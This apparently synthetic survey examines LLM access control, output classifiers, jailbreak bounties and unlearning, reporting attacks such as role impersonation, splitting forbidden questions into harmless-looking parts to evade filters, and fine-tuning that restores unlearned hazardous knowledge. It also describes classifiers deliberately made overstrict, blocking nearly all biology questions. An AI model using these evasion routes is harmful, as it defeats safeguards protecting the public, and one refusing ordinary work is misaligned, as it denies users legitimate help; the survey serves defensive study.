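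*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called AAAC that needs no training. For each department of a company, the system averages the model's activations on sample questions to get an anchor. When an employee asks something, the system measures how far the activations for her question are from her department's anchor. If the activations are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far, it refuses. In between, the system pushes them towards her department's anchor and away from the others.

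They tested this on Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B with 11,000 questions from five departments. The rate of permission violations was 0.005 to 0.009, compared with 0.018 to 0.033 when the rules were in the prompt. But this measure counts restricted terms in the answers, and it probably misses disclosures that are worded differently, since the rate was only 0.025 to 0.047 with no access control. The attack results are more informative. Prompts in which the user impersonated another role succeeded 8 to 10% of the time, compared with 28 to 31% when the rules were in the prompt. That is a large improvement, but an employee who tries ten such prompts may well find one that works.

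AAAC made answers 10 to 25% slower. It had little effect on how well Llama and Qwen met legitimate requests, but Gemma scored 0.752 on this measure with AAAC, down from 0.812 with rules in the prompt.

Sun and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee, and they recommend adding steering to existing access control. Their attack prompts told the model to ignore its rules or to act as a privileged user. An attacker who knew about the steering and searched for prompts that defeat it would be a harder test. The two studies also come largely from the same researchers, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

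When a hospital record has separate fields, deleting the forbidden ones before the model reads the record is simpler than steering. Steering would be more useful when the forbidden details are mixed into prose or when the model learned them in training.

### A separate adapter for each group of records

All the methods so far leave the sensitive information accessible to the model and try to control whether the model uses it. Jayaraman and colleagues instead train a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, on each group of records.

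Their adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model consists largely of matrices, which are tables of weights. LoRA leaves a matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, so the model calculates with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At the size Jayaraman and colleagues used, *B* and *A* together contain about 524,000, or 3% as many, so an organisation can store many adapters beside a single model.

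The system works as follows.

1. The organisation sorts its training records into domains. A domain is a set of records that require the same credentials, such as all files open to the finance group.
2. It freezes the original model and trains one adapter on each domain.
3. When a user logs in, software outside the model looks up which domains she may access. She never handles this list and cannot change it.
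4. The system answers her questions with the original model and her domain's adapter. The other adapters stay switched off.

The researchers prove that this separates the domains. An answer depends on the prompt, the original model and the active adapter. The payroll records had no influence on the original model or the doctors' adapter, so both would be the same if the clinic had never owned any payroll records. A doctor therefore cannot extract the payroll from them, whatever prompt she writes.

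A learned refusal gives no such assurance. The payroll is still in the weights that produce every answer, and training only makes the model likely to refuse certain inputs. The user writes part of the input, so she needs to find just one wording to which the training didn't generalise, and nobody can test every wording. Almheiri's models answered about a quarter of unauthorised requests, although most of these requests used no trick other than asking from the wrong role.

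The proof doesn't cover information that was already in the original model. It also assumes that nobody can log in as someone else and that the organisation sorted its records correctly. If someone has filed an email quoting a colleague's salary with the medical notes, it will reach the doctors.

Weaker designs provide only part of this guarantee. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a user who supplies a valid key gets an adapter with full access, and everyone else gets one trained with a privacy defence. The key determines which adapter is used but doesn't change what that adapter has learned, so the data is only as safe from users without a key as the privacy defence makes it. Someone with a stolen key has full access until the operator replaces the key.

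### What separation costs

Jayaraman and colleagues used an audit to check that the right adapter was active. With one domain's adapter switched on, they tried to distinguish the texts it was trained on from texts belonging to other domains. They scored between 0.93 and 1.00 on four of five datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audit confirms that the software selects the correct adapter. It also means that the adapters have memorised their training texts well enough for an outsider to recognise them. That would normally count as a privacy problem, but here only people allowed to read the texts can use the adapter.

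Each adapter learns from less data, which can make the answers worse. Jayaraman and colleagues compared their system with a single adapter trained on everything. On multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, Llama's accuracy was 49% with separate adapters and 60% with the single one. On a set of factual questions with only about 400 training questions for each of ten subjects, accuracy was 2% with separate adapters and 17% with the single one. On a larger collection of news articles, there was almost no difference.

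The greater difficulty is that most employees have access to more than one domain. The researchers tried three solutions:

- Switching on several adapters at once and averaging their effects costs nothing extra, but performance collapsed beyond two domains.
- Merging the adapters into one beforehand worked better for three or more domains, though quality still declined with each domain they added.
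- Training a new adapter on each combination of domains gave the best results, at the cost of much more training.

Ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations. A real organisation would need far fewer, but in the worst case each record would contribute to 512 adapters, and deleting the record properly would mean retraining all of them.

Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, tested a more sophisticated merging method that accounts for the directions in which adapters change the model. The theory was that adapters interfere when these directions overlap. The method did no better than ordinary averaging, and both scored about 0.005 on Llama and 0.012 on Mistral. Scores so close to zero leave little room for one method to beat another, so the theory may deserve a better test. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also warn against treating their merged adapters as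 strict isolation, because all users share an extra adapter and a secret that entered it would reach everyone.

The rates in the table come from different tests, so a lower rate for one method does not prove that it is better.

| Method | Test | Access violations | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Hospital records (Sun and colleagues) | 9.0% and 42.2% of answers | Slight for Llama, large for Qwen |
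| Second model as checker | Database questions (Klisura and colleagues) | 5.5% with short policies, more with long ones | Wrongly refuses some valid queries |
| Fine-tuned refusals | Organisations with 20 roles (Almheiri and colleagues) | 24 to 34% of unauthorised requests | Refuses 17 to 23% of valid requests |
| Trained steering | Hospital records (Sun and colleagues) | 0.0% and 2.5% of answers | Small |
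| Steering by anchors | Questions from five departments (Zhang and colleagues) | 8 to 10% of impersonation attacks | 10 to 25% slower |
| One adapter per domain | Five datasets (Jayaraman and colleagues) | None across domains, if the proof's conditions hold | Larger with little data or several domains |

Separate adapters are a good choice for an organisation that has already sorted its records by permission and whose staff fall into a few stable groups. If permissions change every week, retraining would be a burden, and the organisation would probably do better to leave the records out of training and use retrieval.

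### Vetted users and public users

A clinic already knows who its staff are, but a company that sells a model to the public has to identify its customers before it can treat them differently.

Anthropic serves Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved users, and both run on the same underlying model. Public users face additional safeguards, including the classifiers and their fallback model. The company also has a Cyber Verification Program for security work, which had three tiers in October 2026. Multiple tiers let a developer require more evidence about a customer before lifting more restrictions.

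The case for vetting users is that a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A hospital's security engineer and a criminal may use the same words to ask how to exploit a software flaw. A classifier given only the request has to treat them alike. Knowing that the engineer works for the hospital gives the developer a reason to help her and not the criminal.

This boundary is easier to get past than the one between adapters, because the hazardous knowledge is in the weights used for every user. A member of the public who gets a request past the classifiers can reach that knowledge without approval. A developer could strengthen the boundary by keeping such knowledge in a separate module and loading it only for vetted users. Some researchers build such modules into a model during its initial training.

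Vetting also takes time, which a defender whose systems are under attack may not have. Some legitimate researchers will not get access, and approval is likely to be hardest for those without an employer or university to vouch for them. Having only the public version can be a real loss, especially for the professional biologists whom Anthropic advises not to rely on it.

In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described users who evaded its regional or identity checks. The experiments on role-based access mostly set this problem aside. Jayaraman and colleagues assume that users cannot tamper with their credentials, and Zhang and colleagues exclude stolen logins and impersonated accounts from the attacks they consider. Those assumptions are reasonable inside a company with a good login system, but much less safe for a service open to customers worldwide, where a false identity may be easier to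 obtain than a prompt that defeats the safeguards. Identity checks also can't prevent misuse by someone who passed them honestly.

Developers reply that the alternative is to withhold the model from everyone. This is a good answer to the complaint that tiers exclude some deserving researchers, since withholding the model would exclude them too, along with all the defenders who now have access. It is a weaker answer to worries about misuse, because withholding the model would also stop people who use false identities to get access. It also does not settle where the line between the tiers should be. A developer can accept the argument and still process applications faster, or find ways to vet researchers who have no institutional affiliation.

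## How do prompt and output filters work, what do they cost and what do they miss?

Users without vetted access get a public model, and filters are the main safeguard that keeps its hazardous knowledge from them. These filters range from simple checks of an answer against a list of words to elaborate systems that combine a second language model with measurements taken inside the public model.

### Matching names and numbers

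Filters can search for sensitive information that has a fixed form. A US Social Security number has nine digits, usually written in groups of three, two and four, so a filter can search an answer for that pattern and replace any match with asterisks. A filter can test for payment card numbers more strictly, because the final digit is calculated from the others with the Luhn formula. About one in ten random strings of digits satisfies the formula, so a filter that checks it will ignore about nine in ten order numbers of the same length as a card number.

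Pattern filters cost almost nothing to run, and an administrator can see exactly why one of them blocked something. But they miss information in an unexpected form, such as a Social Security number spelled out in words. Names are even harder to filter because they have no common pattern, so the operator has to list them. If the list includes "Grace Hill", the filter will also block mentions of other people with that name, and it will miss "G. Hill" and "the head of the Leeds office".

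Longer passages cause a similar problem. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that stopped a model from ever repeating its training text word for word, but the model still leaked training data. Small changes to the style a prompt asked for got the information out, and sometimes the original prompt worked unchanged. The problem isn't limited to the now outdated models they tested, because a paraphrase of somebody's medical history reveals as much as the original.

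### Classifiers trained from written rules

A classifier can detect a forbidden subject even when nobody listed the wording in advance. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic built to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

1. Staff write a "constitution", which lists in plain language what the model may and may not help with. Explaining high-school chemistry is on the first list, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is on the second.
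2. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for the categories on both lists.
3. Software varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known tricks for getting past safeguards. Another model invents new tricks.
4. Engineers fine-tune two language models on the results, together with a large stock of ordinary harmless text. One model checks prompts and the other checks answers.

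If a new danger appears, staff can edit the lists and repeat the process. Without the list of permitted subjects, the classifiers block too many harmless questions.

After each token the main model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. Filtering also depends on the software around the classifier. In one test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens, or about 96 words, after the classifier had flagged an answer.

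Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works on most questions in a field. They argue that a jailbreak that works only once would be of little help to someone without expertise who wanted to build a weapon, because that person would need detailed answers to many different questions and could not tell which answers were wrong.

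In a test of the classifiers, 405 people were invited to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with prizes of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a method that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody got more than six answers at full detail.

This prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers that were practical to deploy. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. With these classifiers, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test on chemical weapons, compared with 14% without them. The best evidence of security and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems, and an automated test is easier to pass than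 one against people who can adapt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that someone found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty.

### Reading the whole exchange

When one classifier checks only the prompt and another checks only the answer, they can miss answers that look harmless alone and are recognisably harmful only next to the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that exploited this gap.

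The attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Someone who gets past the filters this way may therefore receive wrong instructions. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then reads the answer in batches alongside the prompt. Testers found serious attacks about half as often per attempt. An attack counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The exchange classifier required 50% more computing than the separate classifiers.

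### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most of that computing is used on harmless conversations. A two-stage design saves it by running a lightweight check on every exchange and sending only the suspicious ones to the stronger classifier.

The cheapest first check is a linear probe. It uses the activations that the main model has already computed while reading and writing. For each token, the probe calculates

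*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of activations from all the model's layers, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. On the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B this would take about 377,000 operations per token, by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

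A single token can score high by chance, so the system averages scores over neighbouring tokens. The full check has four steps.

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. This happened for about 94.5% of traffic in a trial.
3. For the other 5.5%, a fine-tuned language model reads both the prompt and the answer.
4. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and blocks the exchange if the total is too high.

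Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check. About one in 110 of the exchanges it passed on was blocked. Combining the probe's and the classifier's scores also works better than using either alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The trial ran on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. It was a shadow deployment, so the system recorded what it would have blocked but didn't block anything. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic estimates the extra computing at roughly 1%. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious attack, which was not a universal jailbreak.

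| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious attacks found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

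The cost saving is large and hard to dispute, but the security gain is less certain because testers found so few serious attacks. If the last design were no more secure than the first, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 serious attacks in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time.

The new design also explains less of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% than it seems to, because separate classifiers already flagged only 0.073% of traffic in this comparison.

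Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table that the paid testers had missed, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even at the low false positive rates of Anthropic's filters, most blocked requests are probably harmless. Suppose again that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that the filter detects 90% of them. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it blocks about 500 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones, so 15% of the blocked requests are harmful. At the first generation's rate of 0.38%, it blocks about 3,800 harmless requests, and the harmful share falls to 2.3%.

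Catching more of the harmful requests would hardly change this. If a filter caught all 100 at the 0.05% false positive rate, five out of six of its blocks would still be wrong. The filter that catches 90 would need a false positive rate of about 0.009% for half its blocks to be correct.

The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are, which outsiders don't know. If 1,000 in a million requests were harmful, the filter would catch 900 of them and block about 500 harmless ones, so most of its blocks would be correct. The 0.05% figure also only approximates the false positive rate, because it includes any flagged requests that really were harmful.

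One block is therefore weak evidence against a user. A company that closed accounts after a single flag might mostly close accounts belonging to innocent users. It makes more sense to respond mildly to a single flag, for example by having another model answer, and to investigate accounts that trigger the filter repeatedly.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic adopted this milder response when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists four subjects that trigger its new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, and some work on building advanced language models. Anthropic's own apps automatically send flagged requests to a weaker Claude Opus model and notify the user. Developers who use the API get a refusal unless they have set up the fallback themselves.

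At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The figure in the earlier trial was 0.05%, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers cover more subjects. Anthropic had deliberately made the new classifiers too strict. It was no longer confident that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough, and it preferred releasing the model with almost all biology blocked to delaying it by weeks or months.

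Fallbacks averaged under 5% but were spread unevenly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A virologist was in effect using a different model, even though the filters hardly affected most users.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the constitution, with advice from outside experts, to describe harmless uses in more detail. Fable could now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it didn't publish a detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter became easier to get past. Any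 loss in detection may well be small, since the first version blocked so many obviously harmless requests.

Professional biologists gained much less. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the subjects that may cause a fallback.

The filters also made the model hard to evaluate. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus answered the questions that Fable's filters blocked, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted those questions as failures. The organisers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. In some cases Opus took over partway through, and only a separate log recorded the switch.

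The first way of scoring describes what a user of Anthropic's apps receives, and the second is closer to what a developer who hasn't set up the fallback receives. Neither measures what the underlying model can do, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds that any score will go out of date when Anthropic adjusts the classifiers.

### Keeping the prompts for 30 days

Fable 5 also came with a new rule that Anthropic would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those of business customers who could previously opt out. Anthropic's original terms allowed it to keep them longer for safety investigations or where the law required it. The company wanted the records to detect attacks spread over many requests, which a filter that checks one exchange at a time can miss.

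Anthropic's former data retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 protected one kind of sensitive information by having the company store another. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept a copy of its secret questions. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, and Microsoft restricted their use by its own staff.

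Anthropic backed down within three months. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic presented as giving customers complete privacy.

### A pause until the filters improve

By 30 November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

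The standard rises because the same miss rate allows more harm when the model is more capable. The pause also shows that filtering can delay a model's release, in addition to using computing and causing refusals. In June Anthropic accepted a crude filter so it could release a model sooner, but by November it was holding models back because the filters weren't good enough.

### The same words for different purposes

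Better training can't remove all of a classifier's limits. One is that a request often doesn't reveal its purpose, which is the reason for vetting users. In biology, even the work itself may not reveal it. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Someone planning an attack can therefore present the work as ordinary research. More training examples can't fully solve this, because the harmful and legitimate examples would differ only in their labels.

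### Harmless answers that add up

Users can work out information that a filter blocks from answers that it allows, just as a manager can work out a colleague's salary from documents she is allowed to read. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested this on biology and chemistry questions that serve as stand-ins for weapons knowledge and that a filter called Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. A small language model broke each question into harmless-looking ones, put these to a larger model that had the same filter on its inputs and outputs, and combined the answers.

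They measured how much the small model learned. If it gave the correct answer a probability of *p*₀ beforehand and *p*₁ afterwards, the leakage is

*p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

With natural logarithms, a rise from 25%, a pure guess among four options, to 90% counts as 0.9 × log(3.6), or about 1.15. On the biology questions, splitting the question averaged 0.95 with one small model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for an ordinary jailbreak method. Splitting also raised fewer flags per biology attack, 0.34 and 0.03 compared with 1.15 and 0.13.

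The experiment shows that a filter can classify every answer correctly under its own rules and still let the forbidden information through. However, choosing the right option in a multiple-choice test is very different from carrying out a dangerous procedure, and some of the experiment's averages are highly uncertain.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that capping the total forbidden information a model's answers reveal makes the model less useful. A developer can set such a cap by, for example, randomly withholding some answers, with a higher probability for those that could reveal more. But the same answers are useful to students and doctors, who would lose some of them too.

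A company that keeps records can look for the pieces across a user's conversations. This works better than checking each exchange alone, and it was Anthropic's reason for the 30-day rule. Searching this way works less well against someone who uses several accounts, and hardly at all against someone who asks different companies' models for different pieces.

### What a filter has to know

A filter needs some description of what it should catch, whereas permission-aware retrieval can withhold a contract without anyone describing its contents. The filter's description can itself be sensitive, since a list of names to block reveals who has something to protect. The operator can instead store hashes, which are hard-to-reverse codes computed from the entries, but this does little to protect short numbers. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so anyone who obtains a list of ordinary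 hashes can hash every number and look for matches.

Classifiers for hazardous knowledge have a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs on harmful answers written by an unrestricted model, which meant creating a collection of the text they wanted to keep from users. The problem is more basic for personal data, because a developer often doesn't know which phone numbers its model has memorised and so can't list them.

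A block can also reveal that there is something to hide. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They found other names that triggered the error, including those of an Australian mayor and an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had earlier invented accusations. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it restored the name within days.

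The abrupt stops suggested a simple output filter, and they backfired by leading many people who had never heard of these men to ask why ChatGPT wouldn't name them. The filter also affected everyone named David Mayer because it couldn't distinguish between people with the same name.

A developer could avoid such attention by hiding the block, for instance by switching to a weaker model without telling the user. But then a doctor might unknowingly rely on the weaker model's answer, and nobody could report a mistaken block. Visible notices seem better for most subjects, even though they help attackers find the filter's boundary.

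### A limit from cryptography

Filters usually have to use much less computing power than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can make a prompt filter fail completely.

Ball and colleagues prove that, if time-lock puzzles are secure, there are models for which no sufficiently fast prompt filter works. A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic method for hiding a message so that reading it takes a chosen amount of computing. The puzzle is quick to make, but solving it requires a long series of steps that must be done in order, so using more computers at once doesn't help. If a prompt hides a harmful request in such a puzzle, a model with enough time can solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle or even distinguish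 the prompt from an innocent one.

Making the filter as powerful as the model would be an unsatisfactory solution, because the filter would then cost about as much to run as the model, and the developer would need some way to check the filter too.

A second theorem, on output filters, shows that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even when the filter has more computing power than the model. The theorem applies only to harm that is hard to recognise from the text. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The theorem is much less worrying for a filter that looks for home addresses.

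The theorems prove that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that the ones they construct are contrived. The proofs therefore rule out a general method for making every model safe with a fast external filter, but they don't show that the filters on a particular model will fail. The main theorem also assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals. Anthropic's probe reads the model's activations, so it falls at least partly outside this assumption, but this doesn't prove that the probe is secure.

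Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, for example, attackers stole over $60 million through a flaw in a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Experts had considered that kind of flaw mostly theoretical. The attacks on Anthropic's separate classifiers partly support this view. They were far simpler than time-lock puzzles, but they also relied on the main model interpreting something that the classifiers missed.

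### Making attacks slow and expensive

Filters can still be useful despite these limits. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

There is some evidence that filters achieve this. Testers who found universal jailbreaks for the separate classifiers needed 27 hours on average, and the only one they found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. An attacker sends thousands of suspicious prompts in that time, and each one gives the company a chance to close the account. Anthropic also charges for many blocked requests, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards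 one in a short test.

How much this helps depends on the attacker. A hundred hours of work will deter most individuals but is trivial for a government with a weapons programme, and Anthropic names such well-resourced groups among its reasons for the strict biology filter. The work required can also drop suddenly, because once somebody publishes a working method, everyone else can use it until the company repairs the filter.

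How much an imperfect filter helps also depends on the information it protects. Someone trying to make a weapon needs many correct answers, so a filter that blocks most of them can still make the project fail. A stalker needs only one address, so slowing an attacker down protects personal data much less, and a filter that works 99% of the time may not be good enough.

No filter, not even the probe that reads the model's activations, protects against someone who has the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so a thief who copied the public model would also have the restricted one. To hinder the thief, the developer would have to change the weights.

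## Does unlearning remove information from a model's weights?

Unlearning is meant to remove sensitive information from a model's weights, so that even someone who steals them cannot recover it. If it succeeded completely, neither prompting nor further training on other subjects could bring the information back. In most published tests, at least some of the information has come back, often with very little effort.

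### Retraining without the data

Retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted documents removes them exactly. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines an unlearning method as exact if the weights it produces follow the same probability distribution as the weights that retraining would produce. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. Giving the same answers to a set of test prompts is not enough, since the two models might differ on a prompt that nobody tried.

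Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, describe full retraining as generally infeasible for modern language models. It costs about as much as the original training, and the developer would have to repeat it whenever new unlearning requests arrived. The developer also has to know which documents to leave out. That is manageable for one newspaper's articles, but Lee, Foote and colleagues note in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that removing a dangerous ability would mean labelling the entire training collection.

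Researchers have therefore looked for approximations that start from the finished model and train it a little more. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve of these and ran each for 125 steps with four texts per step, whereas a model's original training covers trillions of tokens. Most such methods look for weights θ that make this sum small:

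*F*(θ) + λ*R*(θ)

Here *F* measures how much of the forget set the model still shows, *R* measures how much worse the model has become on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in how they define *F*.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Ordinary training makes the training text more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. If *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the answer *y* after the question *x*, gradient ascent minimises

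*F*(θ) = average of log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the forget set

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. The procedure therefore keeps changing weights that the model also uses for other things. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a test in which gradient ascent alone destroyed nearly all of the model's usefulness. Adding a retain term limited the loss of usefulness to 18%.

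Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows the process down. Developers often train models on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. NPO uses only the worse half, and treats everything in the forget set as an answer to avoid. It minimises

*F*(θ) = average of −(2/β) log σ(−β log(*p* / *p*₀))

where *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the same answer, σ again converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. If *r* is the ratio *p*/*p*₀, the push on each answer equals 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β) times the push under gradient ascent. At the start *r* is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. With β = 0.1, NPO's push falls to two-thirds once the answer is a thousand times less likely than before, and to 2% once it is 10²⁰ times less likely. That sounds extreme, but the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens,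 so it can fall that far. NPO therefore loses interest, so to speak, in answers that the model has almost stopped giving.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the answers alone and works on the activations inside the model. Let *h*(*x*) be the activations at a chosen layer when the model reads the text *x*, and *h*₀(*x*) the activations of the original model. RMU uses

*F*(θ) = average of ‖*h*(*x*) − *cu*‖² over the forget set

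*R*(θ) = average of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖² over the retain set

The vector *u* is a fixed random direction, and *c* sets how far along it the activations should go. Text about the forbidden subject then produces much the same meaningless activations regardless of its content, so the later layers receive little useful information. The retain term keeps the activations for other text close to what they were.

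The model can satisfy this formula without losing a fact. It can detect the forbidden subject and scramble its activations from then on, leaving the weights that encode the fact unchanged.

### Invented authors and hazardous knowledge

TOFU, the "task of fictitious unlearning", is one of two tests used in much of this research. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about invented authors, whom no other text mentions, and then try to make it forget some of them. They can also produce an exact comparison with little compute by fine-tuning a second copy only on the authors that the model should remember.

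WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that the model learned in its original training. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, each with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Successful unlearning should reduce the score to about that level without lowering the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 general subjects.

RMU looked excellent by this standard. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that RMU reduced the biology score of the open-weight model Zephyr-7B from 64.4% to 29.9%, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

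### Knowledge that comes back

A low score can reflect removal or mere suppression. In 2024 two groups tried to find out which.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines a fact as removed when the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero, so that having the weights would not improve anyone's guess. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an unlearning method removes that fact, the final weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the year had been 1949 and the training data had given that year.

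Directly measuring whether information remains in a model's weights is impractical, so Deeb and Roger tested for it indirectly. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then trained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Since the training facts didn't reveal the test answers, any score well above guessing had to come from information still in the weights.

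For facts learned in the original training, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same additional training. The tests covered RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. These accuracies include lucky guesses, so the 88% overstates how much knowledge returned. For example, if the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, an unlearned model with 88% of that accuracy would score about 53%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model would have regained about 79% of the original model's lead over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

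More aggressive unlearning did not remove the facts. When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the model lost much of its general ability but could still recover the unlearned years.

Unlearning worked better in one test, where Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on the birthdays of invented people and then tried to remove that information. Two of the methods had recovery rates below 35%, which may be little more than guessing. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. TOFU also teaches its facts by fine-tuning, so a method that passes there may fail on something the model learned in its original training.

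Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the retain set, which contained none of the hazardous material. They compared RMU and NPO with DPO, a common way of training a model to refuse.

| Protection | WMDP biology | MMLU | WMDP biology after ten unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 58.1% | Not tested |
| RMU | 29.9% | 57.1% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.1% | 52.7% |
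| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 49.7% | 57.0% |

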